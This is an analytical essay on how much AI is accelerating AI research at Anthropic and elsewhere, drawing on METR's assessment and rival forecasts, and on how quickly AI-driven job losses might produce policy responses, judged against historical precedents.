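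For severe cyberattacks, *C* in the timing condition was September 2026 at the latest, so a public backlash can no longer come first. A backlash could still come before AI that helps design new biological weapons, if Anthropic's June judgement was right and still holds.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to meet the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress over a demanding baseline, the fastest extended progress Anthropic ever made without much help from AI.

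A doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend looks likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. A doubling caused by hiring more people or buying more chips doesn't count. But Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has already observed.

#### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A small METR team worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,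 research group says*.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, figures on the cost of running its AI agents, and employee surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 people, but could not ask them about the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

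METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index is a fair measure of progress, Anthropic now makes almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

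The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, in which case it is now partly catching up. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

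METR limits this judgement to "well-specified tasks", which have checkable answers. Progress on vaguer work could be slower. METR also gives reasons it might be underestimating the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have recently increased again.

Outsiders could easily have missed the change, because some of the strongest evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that adding internal models raises the estimated factor from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only public models, one could still argue that the trend jumped once, when the Mythos line appeared, and was otherwise unchanged.

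#### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

AI's own contribution is smaller than the headline figure of 1.9. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old pace, it adds about 0.7, so Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI R&D acceleration, as the term is used here, would then be 1.9 divided by 1.2, or about 1.6.

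Employees' own estimates are far higher. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal polls, and METR considers them hard to interpret. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain was very unlikely to be true if taken literally, because AI would have to help as much as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

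OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on AI use within the company, gives a lower figure. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If that is the most they would give up, they think 60 people with agents can do roughly what 100 could do without them, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's polls measured something different at a different company, but a gap this large is still a reason not to rely on either number.

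AI mostly speeds up Anthropic's research by helping people. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might do so soon. METR also saw no significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or of chips for experiments, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against Epoch AI's expectation that scarce chips would limit the benefit of automated research, but METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in its conclusion.

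#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could show competitors how to go faster. This concern is reasonable if the findings are right, but it also means that the public will see less of the evidence as it becomes more important.

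Readers can see the index and argue about the factor of 1.9. But METR's reasons for crediting most of the current speedup to AI are among the redacted material, so readers mostly have to trust METR about the cause.

#### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report, so "less than two" was accurate but not very informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic had privately called it plausible that the true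 factor exceeded two, though the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

On November 2, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She reasoned that the policy requires progress to be about twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI, and that METR had found both.

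On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In its assessment of Mythos 5.2, published the day before, it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the first concerns where the company's research is heading and the second concerns a single model.

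Outsiders can't check the determination. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. It also had METR leave its forecasts for future models out of the public report. This passage is a warning about risk, and companies face legal trouble for misleading investors. Both facts weigh against the suspicion that a company preparing to sell shares would exaggerate its progress.

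Anthropic's disclosures also bear on how much notice the public will get. In its first filing, on October 26, the company warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. Anthropic noticed late even with all the internal data, so legislators would learn of an acceleration even later.

#### What a doubling requires of the researchers

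Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if overall progress has doubled. Capability depends on effective compute, and because that is a product, the growth rates of training compute and algorithms add up. Let *a* be the old growth rate of algorithms and *k* that of training compute. If total progress doubles while training compute grows no faster than before, the new growth rate of algorithms must be

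2(*a* + *k*) − *k* = 2*a* + *k*,

which is 2 + *k*/*a* times the old rate. If training compute used to grow half as fast as algorithms improved, algorithms now have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If the two used to grow equally fast, the factor is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and how much of it comes from AI.

Cotra also assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so if the number of chips stays the same, progress rises with the square root of labor. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. She raises her estimate to about ten times as much because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported.

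The estimate is very sensitive to its starting point. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as it appears to be when the analysis includes other developers' models, the same steps give about a threefold increase in labor. The match with the employees' figure supports Cotra's estimate only if METR's higher figure is right and the employees can judge their own productivity.

Even the low end of Cotra's range for algorithms is above the 1.3 to 1.8 times that Davidson expected once AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work. If Cotra is right, either AI can already do more than a fifth of that work, or AI research has been automated faster than the rest of the economy, which could happen when developers use their best models before anyone else does.

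### AI that does the research on its own

No developer's policy gives a date for dangerous capabilities, so forecasters usually extrapolate from measures of what AI can do today. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR updated it on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on abilities that matter for AI research.

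Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a week, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Going from a week to a working year of about 50 weeks takes between five and six doublings. If the trend continued, AI would be able to complete year-long tasks in the summer of 2028.

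Models did much worse on METR's tests of judgement. In one, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason. Developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy in coding and mathematics because software can check the answer. It is much harder for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm.

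A system that can finish a week's programming but can't tell whether an experiment is worth running needs a person to decide what it should do. How soon AI can automate research therefore depends heavily on whether progress on tasks with checkable results carries over to judgement. Kapoor, who co-wrote AI as Normal Technology, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

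#### Naam's objection

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do, even in programming and research. He uses data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. Agents at Google succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, after he adjusts it upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark estimates are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

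Part of the gap exists because METR measures tasks by timing generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of more than three times at OpenAI and four at Google.

If the gap stayed at thirty-three times, it would only delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the horizon at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. If he is right, adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecasts.

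The best reply comes from OpenAI's own figures. The table shows how often its agents completed research tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. This rapid improvement on real work is consistent with Naam's claim, because he looks only at tasks on which agents succeed 80 percent of the time.

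A rough calculation shows how much the choice of success rate matters. The calculation assumes that each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a constant factor, estimated separately for March and October. Between those months, the task length at which agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months, while the length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each month's curve is fitted to only two data points, and the 80 percent figures lie far outside the data. Still, agents seem to be getting much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones.

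The success rate that matters depends on how closely someone checks the agent's work. A researcher who can spot bad results quickly may gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time, since she can throw away the failures. An agent that works alone for a month needs to be far more reliable, because later steps build on its early mistakes. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt early dates for full automation, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI is already speeding up research.

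METR based its estimate of the speedup at Anthropic on how quickly the company's models were improving, not on the length of tasks that agents complete. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) had reached a similar conclusion using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that this increase implied coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful given how little of the extra code elsewhere has turned into finished software. Others at METR disagree with him.

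Naam also questions the evidence from Anthropic, because he thinks much of the company's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speedup. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but not other kinds of spending. Outsiders can't determine how much of the speedup AI has caused until Anthropic publishes more.

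OpenAI's data also show that automation is uneven across research tasks. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 percent in launching them, and 25 percent in writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research.

#### How far apart the forecasts are

The earliest dates assume that research will keep accelerating because faster research produces better AI researchers. Cotra calculates that, on this assumption, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year of November 2026. She says this is much earlier than most outside researchers have projected, including the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

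That group later moved its dates back, but Anthropic's pace is now close to the original scenario's. Cotra converts METR's result to a two- to threefold speedup in algorithmic progress in October 2026. *AI 2027* reaches that pace between late 2026 and January 2027. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the scenario.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings, reports that this share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Todd's extrapolation suggests that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. But the last part of a job is often the hardest to automate, and METR's results suggest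 that in AI research this will be the work that needs judgement.

OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, not a forecast, and OpenAI could meet it with a system that still relied on people to choose the research questions. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that recursive self-improvement will occur by the end of 2028, according to Futu. OpenAI and Clark have inside knowledge, but OpenAI and Anthropic also benefit when people believe powerful AI is near.

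The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predictions.

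These dates are less comparable with the others than they look. Full automation of AI research should come before AI surpasses nearly all lawyers, teachers and therapists, perhaps many years before. The panel also answered before METR's assessment. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Other forecasters have also underestimated AI capabilities in the past year. Cotra's forecast of what AI agents could do by the end of 2026 looked too low by March, when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By then Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Recent forecasts of job losses have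 instead been too high, as Altman admitted about his own.

Full automation by the end of 2027 would require the acceleration to compound and AI's judgement to improve quickly, and there is little public evidence that its judgement is improving quickly. A date near 2050 would require a long stall in work that has sped up every year so far. The late 2020s and early 2030s are easier to defend than either, although Anthropic holds much of the best evidence. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next frontier model from November to January changes these dates by only weeks.

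| Capability | Status or forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cyberattacks (OpenAI's Critical level) | Reached by September 1, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Not reached by Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | About 1.9 times the earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly due to AI | METR |
| AI doubling the pace of progress | Declared met on November 10, 2026, based on expected future models | Anthropic, in Zinner |
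| Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausible by the end of 2027 | Todd, in Mowshowitz |
| Superintelligence | By late 2027, if acceleration compounds | Cotra |
| Automated AI researcher | Company target of March 2028 | OpenAI, in The Indian Express |
| Recursive self-improvement | 60 percent chance by the end of 2028 | Clark, in Futu |
| AI better than 90 percent of professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Medians of 2047 and 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

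## Estimating how long job losses take to change policy

Governments have sometimes responded to mass job losses within weeks and sometimes taken more than a decade. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid. Chinese imports began to eliminate large numbers of American factory jobs after 2001, but the United States did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018. How long governments take to respond to AI job losses depends largely on which of these cases the losses resemble.

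### Four steps from job losses to a binding law

Before a government restricts AI because of lost jobs, enough people have to notice the losses and blame AI for them. A party or a president then has to take up the demand for restrictions, and a law or executive order has to take effect. The policy lag starts when job losses become visible, so it includes the time it takes for the belief that AI is to blame to spread from the people affected to the wider electorate.

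How fast people notice job losses depends partly on where they fall. Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, expects losses across many regions and sectors to attract more attention, because most people would know an example. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, argue nearly the opposite about Chinese imports. People could easily recognize imports as the cause of job losses because the damage was concentrated in particular industries and places. Both may be right, depending on the size of the loss. Hardly anyone outside the affected families would notice 30,000 lost jobs spread across the whole country, but in one city with 300,000 workers they would be one job in ten. Millions of losses would be obvious wherever they fell. AI displacement so far is small and geographically scattered, with no equivalent of a closed factory.

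Americans have also been slower to blame automation than trade. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, had Americans read a story about automation and found no increase in their support for government intervention. The readers did not consider automation especially unfair to workers and thought companies were justified in automating. But people who have lost a job may see it differently. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, cite a 2014 poll in which more than a third of unemployed Americans who were able to work named automation as a main reason they were out of work.

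AI companies may find it harder to avoid blame than robot manufacturers did. Few voters could name a company that makes industrial robots, but many have heard of OpenAI, and the heads of AI companies have themselves predicted the job losses.

Political parties then need a reason to campaign on the issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that parties hesitate because nobody knows who will gain and who will lose from AI in the long run, so they can't tell which voters to court. Populist parties look for issues that divide people sharply, but most people's views on AI are moderate. Heavy job losses in a few large occupations would at least show parties who had lost out.

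The last step can take a day or several years. A president can sign an order immediately if existing law gives him the authority, though a court may block it. A new law usually needs a majority in the House and 60 votes in the Senate. If the people in power refuse to act, voters have to wait for an election to replace them. AI job losses that become visible in January 2028 would come ten months before a federal election, and a new president and Congress could take office in January 2029. If the losses become visible a year later, voters have to wait 22 months for a congressional election and almost four years to choose another president.

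Congress could shorten the last step by passing a law in advance that takes effect only when job losses reach a set level. Andy Hall, the political scientist who wrote the Free Systems essay, proposes such laws to make AI companies share their profits and compensate displaced workers. In principle, a law like this could limit the training of new models instead. Either version would require a measure of AI job losses that both parties trusted, and Hall says nobody can yet attribute unemployment to AI with any precision.

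AI companies hold much of the data that such a measure would need. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 15*, agrees with Hall about the need for measurement but doubts that the companies will be reliable sources. He cites New York Times reporting that an OpenAI executive stopped several internal studies, including one on long-run economic forecasting. If the government had to rely on company data, a dispute about the numbers could delay the trigger, which is meant to save time.

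### Hall's two-point hypothesis

Hall guessed in a piece published on May 13, 2026 that a backlash would require both a two-point rise in unemployment and a clear narrative blaming AI. A rise of that size from the October 2026 rate of 4.1 percent would bring unemployment to about 6 percent and put roughly 3.4 million more people out of work.

Hall bases the threshold on presidential elections. Recent estimates suggest that each additional percentage point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A two-point rise before the 2028 election would therefore lower the Republican share by about two points, which he notes would have been enough to make Trump lose in 2024. A rise of five or six points, as in the Great Recession, would probably lead to a complete Republican defeat. Hall calls the threshold "obviously arbitrary".

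The threshold depends heavily on how close the election would otherwise be. In 2024, Trump won Pennsylvania by 1.7 points and Michigan and Wisconsin by less. If 0.9 percent of voters in those three states had switched from him to Kamala Harris, she would have become president. By Hall's ratio, a one-point rise in unemployment would have been enough. In a landslide year, a three-point rise might not change who wins.

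Hall also acknowledges that the historical ratio may not apply to AI, because it comes from periods when unemployment rose as the economy shrank, while AI could put people out of work during a boom. The link between the economy and votes has also weakened as American politics has become more partisan. If, as some expect, most of the people who lose their jobs are educated city-dwellers who already vote Democratic, Republicans would have fewer votes to lose among them.

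However, voters don't have to lose their own jobs to react. Hall cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that economic downturns shift far more votes than the people directly affected could account for. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg explain this with "mecro-economic voting", in which people judge the national economy less by official statistics than by what is happening to people like themselves, including neighbors, friends and others of a similar age or background. If each of 3.4 million newly unemployed people had 20 friends and relatives of voting age, with no overlap, 68 million voters would know someone affected. The real number would be much smaller because these circles overlap a great deal, but it could still be enough to decide an election.

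Much of the job displacement from AI has fallen on young people. Those who can't find a first job may not vote, but their parents probably do. If these parents talk to one another and conclude that AI is why their children can't find work, a political reaction could begin before unemployment has risen by two percentage points. Otherwise, it could begin much later.

Hall's argument is weakest where it connects voting out a government to restricting AI. The evidence on vote shares shows that voters punish the party in power when unemployment rises, but not that they will ask for action against AI. They could instead elect a new president who promises tax cuts. Whether they ask for action against AI depends entirely on Hall's second condition, the clear narrative.

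Economic growth could also slow the policy response. Hall argues that the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt the financial elite along with farmers and the unemployed. In an AI boom, shareholders would get richer while other people lost their jobs. This might make voters angrier, but the companies they were angry with would have more money to fight regulation.

If the backlash comes, Hall expects demands for bans on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, much heavier taxes, and perhaps intervention in the structure of the largest AI companies. A law can protect jobs without restricting the training of frontier models.

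### Politicians might not wait

Leicht argued in 2025 that parties might act before job losses became large. Promising to protect jobs is an old political tactic that often wins votes. Governments also have measures ready. They can negotiate job guarantees, impose oversight requirements on companies that adopt AI, or ban AI from certain tasks. They can also stop helping the industry, for instance by ending favorable treatment for construction permits, energy projects and public-private partnerships.

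Withdrawing government help could do the most to slow frontier AI, because developers need data centers and electricity to train larger models. A government that wanted to appease angry workers could therefore slow development without passing a law about frontier AI, although existing data centers would keep running.

Leicht bases the case for the political appeal of jobs partly on the January 2025 press conference for Stargate, a planned $500 billion data center project. Executives talked about transforming science, but reporters kept asking about unemployment. Reporters' interest is weak evidence that politicians will act, though. Trump answered that the project would create American jobs, and a president can keep giving that answer while construction continues.

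A dispute within the Republican Party shows how an attempt to protect jobs can fail. In December 2024, the party's populist wing wanted to restrict H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, and its technology wing wanted to keep them. Leicht considers this a trial run for a fight over AI and says the technology wing "somewhat prevailed". He doesn't think the matter is settled, since the Republicans might split once their own voters start losing jobs to AI. Until then, the opposition has the stronger incentive to act early but less power to do so.

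Alliances between AI safety advocates and threatened workers could affect what a law contains. Advocates of SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, sought support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Leicht sees this as a precedent for attaching safety measures to a campaign for jobs. Such a campaign could produce a limit on AI training that workers would not have requested. But it would also give officials who favor technology more reason to treat safety advocates as opponents.

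Hall doubts that governments act so early, arguing that no major American economic policy of the modern era came before the disruption it was meant to address. He and Leicht disagree less than this suggests, because Leicht is describing a party's first moves and Hall is describing a national backlash with punitive demands. An opposition senator can introduce a bill years before Congress is willing to pass it. Early action would probably become law only if politicians believed that voters already wanted it.

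### Warnings barely change what voters want

Researchers have tested whether telling people about automation makes them demand a political response. Battiston and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in October and early November 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictional politician, while a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and offered them a choice of real petitions on Change.org.

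In the control group, 64 percent already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that figure by 6.7 percentage points and the share who gave job losses as a reason by 12.1 points, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about three points. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again, and the statements no longer had a detectable effect on what they wanted from government. Trump's election and the collapse of the German government in between may have hidden a small effect.

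In the same experiment, almost 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did when given the chance at the end of the survey. The researchers point out that 3 percent of Americans would still be several million signatures. But a politician who relied on the 43 percent figure would greatly overestimate how many people were ready to act.

Telling people that job losses will come soon doesn't seem to increase their support for policies to address them. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the messages taken together increased concern about unemployment but had no effect on support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's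 *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only people given the 2060 date became significantly more worried about losing their own jobs, perhaps because they found that forecast more credible. The survey took place in March 2024, when a claim that AI would replace teachers and nurses within two years must have seemed far-fetched.

Other experiments give mixed results:

- Golin and Rauh found that information about automation increased support for redistribution, but had little effect on people's plans to retrain, according to *Beliefs about Bots* (2025).
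- Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about automation and jobs. The information made people less worried, and it moved their policy demands in opposite directions depending on what they had believed before.
- In an experiment that Battiston and colleagues cite, workers watched videos of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. This affected their support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

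The video experiment is probably the best guide to what real displacement would do, because participants saw AI doing their own work instead of reading a prediction about the economy. It is also the one in which people changed their views on policies that restrict technology, rather than on policies that compensate workers. Still, watching a video is much less upsetting than losing a job.

These experiments test warnings and demonstrations, so they are stronger evidence against Leicht's early action than against Hall's hypothesis, which concerns people who have lost work or know someone who has. They suggest that more predictions from AI executives won't produce a slowdown. But most people in the Battiston survey wanted intervention before they read anything, so a politician who wants to intervene may already have enough support.

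### Slow precedents: Chinese imports and robots

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and Autor and colleagues report that its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from other causes, they compared parts of the United States whose industries were more exposed to it with parts whose industries were less exposed, using only the import growth that came from changes within China.

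The effect on Congress appears in the 2010 election and persists until 2016. Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican rose by about 13 percentage points more in a heavily exposed district than in a lightly exposed one. In presidential elections, a similar difference in exposure between counties added about 0.9 points to the Republican vote share between 2000 and 2008, and a little more by 2016. All these estimates are only marginally significant, and the paper calls its evidence "strong though not definitive".

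The reaction in elections therefore took seven to nine years. Broad tariffs took more than 16 years, and by then the surge had mostly ended. Autor and colleagues date the end of China's main burst of productivity growth to the late 2000s. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping to slow AI in time, because the government restricted imports only after most of the damage had happened.

The same shock also made exposed counties with a white majority more likely to elect conservative Republicans and exposed majority-minority counties more likely to elect liberal Democrats, while moderate Democrats lost in both. If AI job losses have a similar effect, Congress could have more members who are angry about AI but find it harder to agree on a bill.

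Some legislators did respond earlier. Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), cited by Autor and colleagues, found that representatives from districts hit by import competition became more likely to vote for protectionist trade bills, especially where elections were close. This supports Leicht's view that politicians respond to job losses before a national consensus forms. But these votes did not lead to a national policy for many years.

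#### When voters are angry about something else

Robots have affected elections but have not led to much policy about robots. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that people in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 were more likely to support the radical right if their work was more exposed to automation. People who lose from automation vote in similar ways to people who lose from globalization, according to a summary from Bocconi University.

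Frey and colleagues compared US voting in 2012 and 2016 and found that Trump gained more support in places where companies had adopted more robots. They calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election. Autor and colleagues calculate that she would also have won those three states if Chinese imports had grown half as much.

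Both claims can be true because the result was so close. Trump won the three states by a combined total of fewer than 80,000 votes, so any factor that moved 1% of voters could have decided the election. The calculations show that automation can change who wins a close election, but they are poor evidence that it caused a mass political movement.

The winner of the 2016 presidential election had campaigned on trade and immigration. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew survey in which 85 percent of Americans favored policies to restrict machines to dangerous jobs, yet Congress passed no such law. People who lose jobs to AI could also vote for candidates who blame immigrants or foreign competition, which might lead to a trade war instead of a limit on AI.

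The British Industrial Revolution is an even slower example, and the closest to what Hall calls "jobless prosperity". Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46 percent while real wages rose only 14 percent, according to estimates in Frey and colleagues' paper. When the Luddites attacked textile machinery from 1811 to 1813, the government sent soldiers against them instead of restricting the machines. Hall says the political adjustment took most of a century, through the rise of the labor movement and socialist parties and a series of revolutions and near-revolutions.

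Colantone sees one reason for optimism about automation. Companies that adopt robots are usually successful, so there should be money to compensate the people who lose out. If governments used AI profits this way, fewer people might suffer, but there would also be less pressure to slow AI down.

### Fast precedents: Covid and the Depression

The Senate passed the Covid relief law before official statistics showed the scale of the job losses. Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020. Late on March 25 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for the CARES Act, which expanded unemployment benefits, sent money to households and lent money to businesses. The next morning the government reported that more than three million people had filed for unemployment benefits in a week. Trump signed the act on March 27. Unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to almost 15 percent in April.

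This was possible because the cause of the job losses was obvious. Businesses closed across the country within days, often on government orders. Members of both parties had constituents in trouble. The law also gave money to workers and companies without making any powerful industry pay for it. A limit on frontier AI would impose large costs on some of the most valuable companies in the world, which would have lawyers and allies in Congress to oppose it.

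A government can act quickly on one part of a problem and slowly on another. Yudkowsky complained, for example, that vaccine regulation was slow during the same emergency. After a sudden wave of AI layoffs, a government might provide extra unemployment benefits within a month but leave the question of AI development to a commission.

The Great Depression falls between the extremes. The stock market crashed in October 1929, and the New Deal began almost three and a half years later, when Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933. Unemployment had been disastrous well before then, but the people in power were unwilling to respond on the scale of the New Deal, and voters had to wait for a presidential election to replace them. Hall adds that Roosevelt also faced pressure from strikes and from movements with more radical demands.

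| Shock | Speed | Breadth | Clear cause? | Time to a major response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports | About a decade | Certain industries and regions | Fairly clear | More than 16 years |
| Industrial robots in the US | Decades | Mostly manufacturing regions | Often unclear | No restriction on robots |
| Great Depression | About three years | Whole economy | Disputed | Almost three and a half years |
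| Covid shutdowns | Weeks | Whole economy | Obvious | Two weeks |
| AI displacement so far | About four years | Young workers in exposed jobs | Disputed | Not yet known |

So far, AI has displaced workers gradually, as Chinese imports did, and its role in job losses is unclear, as the role of robots was. It resembles Covid mainly in its potential breadth, since AI could affect office work in every region and in both parties' districts. A recession could make the job losses sudden as well, but their cause would be less obvious, so the shock would look more like 1929 than 2020. To match Covid in speed, clarity of cause and breadth, AI would have to cause large layoffs across many industries within a few months while the rest of the economy was healthy.

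### Short, middle and long estimates

The lag between job losses and a change in policy could be as short as about six months if several large employers replaced staff with AI at almost the same time and said so, the losses were too large for AI to be dismissed as a pretext, and the president already wanted to restrict AI. He could then use existing powers or withdraw federal support for data centers without waiting for Congress. The Covid law took only two weeks, but a limit on AI would take longer because officials would have to decide which models it covered and defend it in court.

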